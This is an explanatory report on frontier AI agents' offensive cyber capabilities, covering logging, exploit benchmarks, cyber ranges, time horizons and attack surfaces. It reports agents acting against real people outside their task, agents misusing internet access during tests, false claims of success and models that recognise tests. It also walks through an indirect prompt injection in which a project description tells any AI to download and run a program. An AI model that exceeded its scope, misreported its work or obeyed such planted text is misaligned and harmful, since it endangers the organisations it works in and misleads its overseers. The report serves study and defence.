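# Frontier AI cyber capabilities and the risks of autonomous agents that take thousands of actions

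## Agents, actions, logs and the stages of an intrusion

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most are large language models, programs that take in and produce text. Developers now often run them as agents, which means that software around the model carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. An agent can repair a program, book a flight or break into a computer network. Because it works in small steps, a single break-in can leave a very long record. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

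Such systems raise three questions. What do agents add to the attack surface, the set of points where someone could enter a system, extract data from it or make it misbehave? Can anyone monitor so many actions? Do laws and company safeguards keep up with what agents can do? Answering any of these questions requires knowing how an agent works, how an intrusion proceeds and where computers keep records of both.

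### From a model to an agent

A language model only produces text, so it cannot act on a computer system by itself. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as one that runs commands and one that edits files. The model's reply may include a request, in a fixed format, to use one of the tools. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model for its next reply. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. *Building effective agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

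An action is one step by which the agent affects a computer system, such as a command, a file write or a web request. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to stop. Many actions also need a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to another system that the agent may use an account. An instruction to leave the payroll folder alone is text that the model may or may not follow, but if the agent's credential doesn't give access to the folder, the agent can't open it unless it finds another credential or a security flaw. Developers often add a sandbox, a computing environment that is meant to isolate the agent from other systems but may have flaws that let the agent reach them.

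A script also runs commands without a person at the keyboard, but unlike an agent, it follows a path that its programmer fixed beforehand. Anthropic's guide makes the same distinction between workflows, in which code written in advance decides the order of the steps, and agents, in which the model directs its own steps and use of tools. The guide recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take, and warns that errors can compound along the way.

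A reviewer can read a script before it runs and list everything it could do, but nobody can do that for an agent. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test in which the company's model Opus 4.5 had to solve a flight-booking problem under a written policy. The model found a loophole in the policy that the test's designers had not thought of. It failed the test as written but got the customer a better result.

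Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, which matters for security when they run many times. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds at least once in *k* runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and every time with probability *p*^*k*. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets through three runs without a failure only about 42% of the time. An attacker needs only one success, so an agent that breaks in on 5% of runs has about a 92% chance of doing so at least once in fifty runs. The company that operates an agent needs it to behave well every time, and an agent that stays within its permissions on 99% of runs has only a 37% chance of doing so across a hundred runs. These figures are illustrative, and the true numbers could differ substantially because real runs share a model, a harness and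 often a sandbox, so their failures tend to occur together.

A human operator can improvise too, and a skilled one still does it better than an agent at many tasks. But a person works one session at a time and gets tired, and colleagues can ask afterwards what he was trying to do. The operator of an agent can start hundreds of copies at once. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft article on national access to frontier AI, argues that intrusion work that once needed teams of experienced people can now run continuously and in parallel. Some of this depends on the harness as much as on the model, so any claim about what "an agent" can do is about the two together. In another engineering post, Anthropic describes a harness that divides the work among three agents (one plans, one writes code, one evaluates it) and keeps them going through coding sessions of several hours.

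### Weaknesses, and what an intruder does with them

An intrusion usually begins with a vulnerability. With small variations, most definitions in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. This covers more than software bugs. An unchanged default password is a vulnerability, and so is a missing rule about who may approve a new account.

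An exploit is a method, often a piece of code, for taking advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Definitions of "zero-day" vary. NIST's *zero day attack* requires a previously unknown vulnerability. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* requires that the party responsible for fixing the flaw does not know of it. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, counts any vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. If attackers first exploit a flaw while the vendor knows of it but is still working on the fix, it is a zero-day by Google's definition but not by TechTarget's. This report uses Google's definition because a defender without a patch is in the same position whether or not the vendor knows of the flaw.

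By that measure, Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These counts include only zero-days that someone detected and disclosed. Most successful intrusions don't need a zero-day. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute most of them to basic failings, and name unpatched systems, default credentials and exposed services as the familiar weaknesses in the AI-run campaigns observed by the time they wrote. A publicly known flaw (an n-day) stays open on every machine where no one has installed the patch.

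MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of what intruders do. It sorts their behaviour into fifteen tactics, each a goal that an intruder may have. Seven are enough to follow most cases, and a hypothetical data theft shows how they fit together.

Suppose an intruder wants a small firm's payroll file. She begins with reconnaissance, or gathering information, and learns that the firm's public website runs an old version of some forum software with a known flaw. She exploits the flaw to gain initial access, a first foothold in the firm's systems. Execution, which means running her own code on the firm's machine, follows immediately, and with many flaws the two stages happen at the same time.

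The forum software's account can read little beyond its own folder, so she next needs privilege escalation, which means obtaining higher permissions. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, notes that intruders can often enter and explore a network with ordinary access but need higher permissions to reach their objective. She uses a badly configured backup job to become administrator of the web server. She can then open a settings file restricted to administrators and take the password to the firm's file server, which is credential theft. Using the password to sign in to the file server is lateral movement, the step from one compromised machine or account to others. There she finds the payroll file and copies it out of the network, which is exfiltration.

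Real intrusions rarely follow these stages in order. Intruders return to reconnaissance after reaching each new machine, skip escalation when the first account already has enough privileges, and steal credentials several times. Two of MITRE's remaining tactics are directly relevant to records. Stealth covers attempts to pass for normal behaviour, and defense impairment covers attempts to break security tools so that defenders can no longer see what is happening or trust what the tools show.

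The password for the file server was correct, so the server handled the sign-in like any other. MITRE describes a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action, and a computer's log normally has no field to record that.

### Where the records arise

Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft for NIST, give the usual definitions. A log is a record of events within an organisation's computing assets, an event is an observable occurrence in such an asset, and each entry in the log holds information about one specific event. For brevity, "event" below means the entry itself. (Standards in this field move slowly. NIST lists its last final guide to log management under September 2006, and NIST's *Log Management* page has the agency still working through public comments on the 2023 draft.)

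There are four important places to look for a record of an agent's actions. The first is the transcript, which the harness keeps for each run. It contains the agent's actions, their results and, if the developer keeps it, the model's reasoning text. It is the only one of the four that may contain a stated purpose. Whoever runs the agent holds the transcript, so a company attacked by someone else's agent normally won't have it.

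The second is the host, the machine on which a command runs. Its operating system can log each program that starts and each file a program opens. The third is the network, where devices can log which machine connected to which, when, and how much data passed. The fourth is the cloud identity service, which checks credentials, issues tokens and can log every sign-in. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK distinguishes 106 kinds of observable data for business systems alone, including command execution, process creation, file access, network traffic flow and user account authentication.

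One action can therefore produce several events. A single download command starts a program, opens a connection and writes a file, and three different logs may record these events. But systems don't always record every event they can. Scarfone and Souppaya leave each organisation to decide which events to record, and warn that recording more data is not necessarily better, since someone has to store it and read it. Many administrators leave file reads out of the host log because they are so frequent, and an agent on such a host can read a thousand files without creating an entry in that log.

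Most edge devices, the routers and security appliances at the border of a network, produce hardly any host records because they cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices in 2025 and think the true figure is higher, because the missing records make attacks harder to detect.

### Eight actions of a coding agent

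In an invented, harmless example, a company's monthly sales report shows wrong totals, and an employee asks a coding agent to fix the program that produces it. The agent works in a sandbox on a cloud machine. The host log records only program starts. The network log records the destination and size of connections out of the sandbox, but not their contents, because the traffic is encrypted. The identity log records sign-ins and new tokens.

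| Action | Transcript | Host log | Network log | Identity log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the report program with the harness's file tool | Full text of the file | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2. Runs the program's tests | Command and output | 6 program starts | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3. Requests a one-hour token for the test data | Command, with the token masked | 1 program start | 1 connection | 1 new token, with account and time |
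| 4. Downloads a sample sales file | Command and file name | 1 program start | 1 connection | Nothing, as the token is still valid |
| 5. Installs a missing software package | Command and the last lines of output | 4 program starts | 9 connections | Nothing |
| 6. Corrects the report program with the file tool | The changed lines | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7. Runs a one-line script that updates 200 sample files | The script and the word "done" | 1 program start | Nothing | Nothing |
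| 8. Sends the correction to the company's code server | Command and reply | 2 program starts | 1 connection | 1 sign-in by the account "build-bot" |

The eight actions produced 29 events outside the transcript: 15 on the host, 12 on the network and 2 at the identity service. The correction, which was the purpose of the exercise, produced none of them. The package installation, the most routine of the eight actions, produced 13. Some of its program starts came from the package's own installation script, which the agent never read.

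If the harness crashes and loses the transcript, the only remaining evidence of action 6 is the corrected program on the code server. Action 1 leaves no trace. Action 7 appears only as a single program start, and an investigator could not learn from the other three logs that 200 files had changed. Action 7 counts as one action under the definition above because the agent issued one command, although whether it should is debatable. The example shows that the number of actions is a poor measure of how much an agent changed.

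Even when a transcript survives, it may not establish whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the system. An agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the booking exists in the database. Similarly, the coding agent could report that it had delivered its correction after the code server had refused it.

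Combining the logs is also difficult because the systems' clocks may differ. If the host's clock runs 40 seconds slow, the download in action 4 can appear to start before the identity service issued the token that made it possible. For this reason, Scarfone and Souppaya include clock synchronisation among the things an organisation must decide for all its log sources.

If five agents and two employees all use "build-bot", the name in the last row, the sign-in doesn't show which of them it was. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) was still asking industry how organisations might identify agents and how agents differ from similar software. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the NIST project would look at logging that traces each action to the agent's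 own non-human identity, and from there to the person who delegated the permissions.

Without the transcript, a security analyst at this company would find that a shared account had obtained a token, fetched a sales file, made nine outside connections and sent new code to the company's server. An intruder who had stolen the "build-bot" password could leave the same log entries.

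## What cyber capability means and how it is measured

How much harm an AI agent could do and how likely it is to try are separate questions, and the answers can differ widely for the same agent. Press reports on AI and hacking tend to merge them, and often mix in how much a model helps a particular attacker and how often attacks work against an organisation that defends itself. Each of these four questions needs its own kind of test, and a strong result on one may provide little evidence about the others.

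### Capability, propensity, uplift and real-world success

Cyber capability is what an agent can do when someone asks it to. Testers tell the agent to attack, give it suitable tools and usually switch off the developer's safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. A success shows that the agent can do the task at least sometimes, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the agent might have succeeded with a better harness or a longer run.

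Propensity is how likely an agent is to do something that nobody asked it to do. Testers give it ordinary work and look for conduct outside its authorised scope, which is the set of systems and actions that the person responsible for it has permitted. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra is much better at hacking. A lower rate need not mean fewer incidents if customers give the newer model more than twice as much work. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. This is less of a problem for capability tests, because a model that recognises a hacking test still has to break into the machine to pass,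 though it could fail on purpose.

A capability test can also accidentally reveal a model's propensity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested seven models in an exercise of 122 runs. In a few runs, agents acted against real people outside their task.

Uplift is an attacker's chance of success with a model minus the same attacker's chance without it. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of stealing from a certain firm from 1% to 20%, and an expert's from 80% to 85%. The uplift is 19 percentage points for the novice and 5 for the expert, though the expert remains far more dangerous. Uplift also depends on what the attacker can still use without the model, which may include a search engine and last year's models.

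*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, contrasts uplift with autonomy, where the AI carries out the whole attack itself. The report measures uplift with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. But the agents worked without a human partner, so the scores show at most which skills a model could contribute. Measuring uplift directly would require a trial in which comparable people attempt the same attack with and without the model.

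Real-world success is how often attacks work against live defenders, and it depends on the target as much as on the attacker. Nobody can measure it in a laboratory. Most published figures are capability results, so readers have to infer real-world success from them.

### Exploit benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule. The simplest benchmarks for hacking are collections of capture-the-flag challenges. AISI grades its challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them, from a technical background with little security knowledge to ten or more years in security. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

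The Shanghai team's results, from models available by the end of January 2026, were much weaker. Agents solved easy and medium challenges quickly but consistently failed those that required long-range planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own errors. Later models have made both findings outdated.

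Capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles, usually written for the purpose, whereas CyberGym and ExploitGym use vulnerabilities from real software. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Fudan University, classifies CyberGym as a test of reproduction and ExploitGym as a test of exploitation. To reproduce a vulnerability, an agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. That input may only crash the program, and exploiting the flaw is often much harder. CyberGym can also supply extra information about each task, which helps researchers see whether an agent failed because it didn't find the flaw or because it didn't know what to do with it.

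ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far an agent gets from a crash to full control, using 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent first has to reach the faulty code and reproduce the crash. It then tries to read and write memory at will, take control of the order in which the program's instructions run, and finally execute any code it chooses. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading US models averaged about 76%, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20. A skilled person might still be able to finish some of Kimi K3's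 partial exploits by hand, which would count as uplift.

ExploitBench gives the agent a vulnerability at the start, so the agent doesn't have to learn which machines a company runs, steal a password, move between machines or avoid notice. The benchmark can therefore overstate how dangerous an agent is. It can also understate the danger, because an agent that can't write a browser exploit may still get into a company that never changed its default passwords.

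### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which researchers can test an attack safely. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about twenty machines in four segments. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with initial access and may use up to 100 million tokens per run. (Tokens in this sense are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and have nothing to do with the access tokens in a sign-in log.)

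In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI soon published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The July figures come from AISI's joint assessment with CAISI.

| Model | Reported | Average steps, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
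| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Ten runs is a small sample. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% for six. Chance could therefore account for part of the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview. Results on a second cyber range, "Cooling Tower", make a real improvement more likely. The earlier version never completed this range, which is built around industrial control systems, and the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts.

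Small changes in skill also have a large effect on the outcome of long attacks. Suppose every step succeeds with the same probability *q* and one failure ends the attack. The whole attack then succeeds with probability *q*^32. A completion rate of 30% requires *q* to be about 96.3%, and a rate of 60% requires about 98.4%, so raising *q* by about two percentage points doubles the completion rate. Real agents can retry a step, and some steps are far harder than others, so the average number of steps completed is a useful second measure. An attacker may also get what he wants well before step 32.

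The Last Ones isn't public, and its designers planted an attack route in it. AgentCyberRange, built by Liu and colleagues at Fudan, is public and tests both breaking in from outside and what the agent does once inside. One part has 110 vulnerabilities, some of them zero-days, in 15 real web applications. The other has eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, some without any vulnerability. At the hardest setting, the agent receives only a web address or the address of an entry point.

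GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, did best of the six systems that the Fudan team tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside a network. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. Finding the weak point was evidently much of the difficulty on the web tasks, but the agent still failed two-thirds of them with the hints. The team also found that agents missed hidden entry points, gave different results from one run to the next and broke down in attacks with many steps.

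The Shanghai laboratory's PACEbench has a similar purpose. Liu and colleagues there wanted to see whether an agent could carry an attack from reconnaissance to its final goal while adapting to countermeasures, whereas capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time. In February 2026 they expanded PACEbench to 32 environments in four scenarios, including 17 new and more complex cases.

### Time horizons

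Scores on The Last Ones and AgentCyberRange can't be compared directly. Time horizons offer a common scale because they measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50% or 80%.

To calculate one, testers need a human time for each task and the agent's success rate on it. They can then fit a logistic curve, on which the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

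P(success) = σ(α − β log₂ *t*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, in minutes. The number α sets the agent's success rate on a one-minute task, since log₂ 1 is zero. Each doubling of *t* lowers the expression in brackets by β, so a larger β means success declines more steeply.

The horizon at a success rate *p* is the value of *t* at which P equals *p*. Because σ(*x*) equals *p* when *x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), it follows that

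log₂ *t* = (α − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))) / β

For a 50% success rate, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). For 80%, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

An agent with α = 6 and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of 2^6, or 64 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 2^4.614, or about 24 minutes. It would still complete a four-hour task about 13% of the time, which could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. A second agent with α = 3 and β = 0.5 has the same 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is only about 9 minutes because its success declines more gradually with task length. It does worse than the first agent on tasks shorter than 64 minutes and better on longer ones, a difference that the 50% horizon alone doesn't show.

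AISI calculates horizons from its collection of small, self-contained hacking tasks and concentrates on the 80% rate. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% rate. On the logistic model, the two horizons grow by the same factor as long as β doesn't change. In February 2026 AISI put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. With an 8-month doubling time, a horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, so a 16-minute horizon would become 45 minutes. With a 4.7-month doubling time, the factor is about 5.9, and the same horizon would become 94 minutes.

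The two estimates cover overlapping periods, so the change is partly a revision of AISI's view of the past pace. The second estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives for software tasks using data from METR, a research non-profit.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, but AISI could no longer say by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. To find the point where an agent's success rate drops to 80%, testers need tasks that it sometimes fails. If it fails almost none, very different values of α and β fit the results about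 equally well, and the horizon could be almost any large number.

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task keeps results comparable across years, and without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit also lowers the horizons, and it may understate their growth because recent models gain most from larger budgets. The human times are another weakness, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Some tasks that are quick for humans are hard for agents, and some slow ones are easy, so an 80% horizon of one hour doesn't guarantee success on 80% of the one-hour jobs in an actual intrusion.

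### A harder range

AISI responded by building harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has three separately managed parts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that tries to block attacks). The agent started on a machine connected to the network, without credentials. It had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research division's administrator account.

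Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even a perfect score in 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

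The agents' methods were also new to AISI. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The agents in the Shanghai tests, by contrast, rarely recovered from a first mistake.

But they had an easier start than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services and the servers that check sign-ins without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. The result is good evidence that an agent already inside a hardened network can become its administrator, but weak evidence that it could break in from outside. AISI plans to run separate tests that start outside and inside the network.

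A range without a planted route may also have no solution. Before the Astra models succeeded, Sol's failures could have meant that the model was too weak or that the network had no way through. Now it is much more likely that Sol was too weak, at least for the network with the faulty router. The Fudan team reduced this problem by leaving out web vulnerabilities that nobody could exploit without inside knowledge of the program's code.

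### The lag of open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and cut off those who misuse it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, remove its safeguards and share copies. The date when open-weight models reach a given level of cyber capability therefore matters a great deal to defenders.

AISI estimates the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the leading open-weight model is GLM-5.2, from June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on small tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on ranges. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If horizons double every 4.7 months,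 this lag means that open-weight models can handle tasks about a third to a little over half as long as the best closed models can.

Kimi K3's results show how much the lag depends on the measure. In July 2026 it averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, one more than Opus 4.6, which suggests a lag of five months. It also completed the range once, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, but it could not produce a complete exploit for V8. AISI cautions that GLM-5.2's results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. However, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity authority, forecasts that open models with capabilities comparable to Astra's will probably appear during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

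A model's low price may not make up for its weaker capability. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the latter two being open-weight models. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about seventy times for the price of one run with Opus. But V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and if it keeps getting stuck at the same step, the extra runs would add little.

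### From a range to a defended network

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI, in its December post, called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a statement about capability, since a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the result. It doesn't extend to real-world success, because the test left out things that would have made the attack harder.

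The most important omission from these ranges is human defenders. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic endpoint protection, but nobody was watching the alerts or responding to them. A competent company security team would have 15 hours to notice an attack of median length. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC assessment from March 2026 that the attacks of then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. That assessment predates Mythos Preview and the Astra models, and a range without penalties for noise can't show whether they are quieter.

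The few tests with active defences suggest these defences make a substantial difference. Some of the Fudan team's networks contain honeypots, decoy machines that legitimate users have no reason to touch, and others have software that blocks known attacks. Agents triggered the honeypots and left warning signs, but they also changed their attack code until it got past the blocking software. Alias Robotics, a security company, tested an automated defender that closed network ports and changed rules during the attack. Its paper *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. The company makes defensive products, so this result needs independent confirmation.

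Some of the other differences between Zero Energy and real networks help defenders, while others help attackers. The range had no cloud identity service, which most organisations use, and AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. But it also had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that make many companies easy to enter. Haigh told organisations not to treat the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened network or evade a capable security team. He also said the range may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. These judgements are compatible because an attacker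 with many possible targets can choose weak ones.

AISI switched off safeguards in its tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates are difficult to convert into a rate of prevented attacks. A long intrusion requires many requests, and one refusal may stop it, but an attacker can also rephrase a request and try again. AISI overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the task. Results without safeguards describe what an attacker could do with a closed model after defeating its safeguards, but they are close to what anyone with the hardware can do today with an open-weight model.

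Large token budgets are a weaker objection. A hundred-million-token run that costs $85 or $168 is cheap compared with 20 hours of an expert's time.

A high score can also come from cheating. An agent might find a published solution online, recall one from its training data or report a success that never happened. The Fudan team's software therefore checks each claimed success against evidence from the target machine. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and there was no solution to look up because nobody had planted a route. Isolation makes a test less realistic, because real attackers have the internet. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave agents internet access in earlier tests to mirror an attacker's tools. AISI tightened the controls on that access after agents misused it.

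Previously unknown flaws in real software are harder to dismiss as products of an artificial test. During the Fudan evaluation, agents found a zero-day that wasn't part of the benchmark in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile devices. AISI also used a range of models to look for flaws in a staging copy of its own research platform for two weeks. The models helped its staff find a real misconfiguration in the cloud environment that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. They worked alongside the engineers who ran the platform and didn't need to avoid detection.

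## How agents enlarge the attack surface

Tests of cyber capability treat the agent as the attacker, but agents can also be targets. Most work inside ordinary organisations, where they read mail, answer customers and change code. Installing one can make an organisation easier to break into, even if nobody ever uses an agent to attack it.

### From attack surface to risk surface

The term "attack surface" was first used to compare versions of a program. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs. Official definitions have stayed close to that idea. NIST's glossary entry *attack surface* places the points of attack on the boundary of a system or of one of its parts. CISA's glossary, *Explore Terms*, takes its wording from Manadhata and Wing, who did most to turn the idea into a measurement.

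An attacker has to connect to a system, call some part of its code and pass data in or out. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, therefore define the surface as three sets. The methods are the pieces of code through which data enter or leave. The channels are the means by which an outsider connects, such as a network socket. The untrusted data items are files, database records and other stored data that both the attacker and the program can reach. Each member of a set has a weight *d*, which is its damage potential divided by the effort of using it. For a method, damage potential depends on the privileges the code runs with, and effort on the access rights an attacker needs first. The size of the surface is three sums, over methods *m*, channels *c* and data items *i*:

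(Σ *d*(*m*), Σ *d*(*c*), Σ *d*(*i*))

Manadhata and Wing later published a journal version, *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). A high total means that whatever flaws a program has are easier to reach and do more damage, not that it has many flaws. Manadhata and colleagues also prove that, all else being equal, adding a method, channel or data item always adds potential attacks.

Their sums resemble the usual formula for risk, which multiplies the probability of each event by its consequences and adds up the results. They set every probability to 1, because it is so hard to predict which methods contain an undiscovered flaw. The cyber risk surface puts the probabilities back:

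Risk = Σ *p*(*r*) × *h*(*r*)

Here *p*(*r*) is the chance that an attacker successfully uses point *r* within, say, a year, and *h*(*r*) is the resulting harm. Suppose a firm has a website with a 2% chance of a break-in costing £100,000, a remote-access server with a 1% chance of one costing £500,000, and a mailbox for suppliers with a 5% chance of a fraud costing £2,000. Its expected loss is £7,100 a year. The firm then lets an agent read the mailbox and make payments, so a successful fraud could cost £200,000. If the chance of fraud stays at 5%, the expected loss rises to £17,000 a year, even though an outsider still has the same three places to attack.

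Adding up the weights of a system's entry points can also mislead. Manadhata and colleagues compare a system with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 to one with a single entry point of weight 999. The first has the larger total but is intuitively safer. An agent with administrator rights on every system is much like that single high-weight entry point.

### Prompt injection

The text that a harness sends to the model mixes instructions with tool output. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in that text so that the model follows them instead of the user's. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that this works because developers train models to follow instructions, and models are likely to do so whatever the source. *SEAL* (2026), a paper on attacks through an agent's tools, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker controls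 the user's request, from indirect injection, where the instructions are in a web page, file, email or piece of code that the agent reads while doing something else.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant that a user asks to set up a popular software project. The project's description contains a sentence telling any AI to download and run a certain program. The agent fetches the description, the model writes a request to run the program, and the harness carries it out. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction in the fetched text and a tool runs the command unchecked, so preventing either would stop it.

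This changes the weights of the points in the attack surface as well as their number. In Manadhata and colleagues' scheme, a file has more damage potential than a registry entry (a stored setting in Windows) because a file can contain executable code. Once an agent that can run commands reads the organisation's email, a sentence in an email can have the same effect as code. The organisation received such emails before, but they could do little harm unless they deceived a person.

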